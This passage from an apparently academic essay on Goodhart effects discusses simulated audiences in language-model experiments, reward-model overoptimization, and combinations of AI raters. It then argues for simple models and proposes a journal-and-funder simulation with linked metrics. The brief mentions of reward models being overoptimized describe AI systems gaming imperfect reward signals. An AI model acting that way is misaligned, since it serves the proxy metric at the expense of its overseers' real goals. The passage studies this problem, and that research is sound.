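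Experiments with language models have a different problem, since they often use simulated people in place of real ones. El and Zou tested their sales pitches on real people, which supports their finding on persuasion but not their measures of harm. The larger reward model in Wolf and colleagues' experiment may share some flaws with the smaller ones and so miss some of the remaining overoptimization. A simulated audience that judges each text separately also cannot learn to distrust a source that has misled it, as a real audience can.

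Some results hold up with real data. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* reports that the best weighted combination of 100 AI raters matched people's average film ratings with over 70% less error than the best single rater. The reduction was about 52% when the target was ethical judgments from the raters' own language model, given a different prompt. Combinations also matched survey respondents' answers more closely than the best single rater did. However, a simple average of the film raters did worse than the best single rater, so their errors did not just cancel out.

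### The case for simple models

An unrealistic model can still show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. For example, Smaldino and McElreath's simulation shows that research quality can decline even if nobody cheats, although it does not show that selection caused any decline in real science.

Detail makes a model more realistic, but it can hide which assumption matters. Bénabou and Tirole can show that competition is harmful when workers differ in skill but not when they differ in ethics, because they change only that assumption. The cause would be much harder to find in a simulation with twenty other features. Detail can also hide mistakes. A coding error in Smaldino and McElreath's program went uncorrected for about seven years, and somebody would probably have noticed it sooner in a model of two or three equations.

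Simple models are most useful when researchers change one assumption at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds, and least useful for numerical forecasts.

### A test with two linked metrics

A small extension of the earlier search example could test whether many weak optimizers cause as much distortion as one strong optimizer. Suppose there are 1,000 research projects whose goal values follow a standard normal distribution. A journal gives each project a score equal to its goal value plus a random error of the same variance. Laboratories search the projects and submit those with the highest journal scores. A funder then scores the submissions and keeps the best one. The funder's score is

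(1 − *c*) × (goal value + new error) + *c* × journal score

The funder judges independently when *c* = 0 and copies the journal when *c* = 1. An agent's strength is the number of projects it searches, which the experimenter can vary from 1 to 1,000 while keeping the total at 1,000. Distortion is the shortfall from 3.24, the expected goal value of the best project.

The control is a single laboratory that searches all 1,000 projects. It must be allowed to submit as many projects as the weak laboratories do together, or the experiment will confuse the strength of the agents with the number of submissions. To see why, suppose that one project in 500 has a fault that gives it a random, enormous journal score. The expected distortion is roughly:

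| Laboratories and submissions | Independent funder (*c* = 0) | Linked funder (*c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, one submission | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| One laboratory, 100 submissions | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 100 laboratories, one submission each | 0.8 | 2.9 |

The middle row shows that the safety benefit comes from giving the funder more projects to choose from. Linking the metrics removes this benefit, because the funder's score then includes the same faults. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would instead suggest that weak optimizers are much safer when the funder is independent.

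In this basic version, dividing the search makes almost no difference, which is what makes it a useful starting point. Researchers could then add one feature at a time and see whether a gap opens between the 100 laboratories and the control:

- laboratories spend some of their effort on raising journal scores without improving the project;
- new laboratories copy the methods of those that win funding;
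- last year's grants raise this year's journal scores, so that the link runs both ways;
- the funder lowers *c* after bad results.

They should also repeat each test with different error distributions because the tails of the error determine whether further optimization is useless or harmful, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* explains.

Researchers could also estimate the link *c* from real data. A funder could ask some reviewers to score proposals with the applicants' publication lists and others to score the same proposals without them. The difference between the two sets of scores would show how much the funder's metric depends on the journals' metric.
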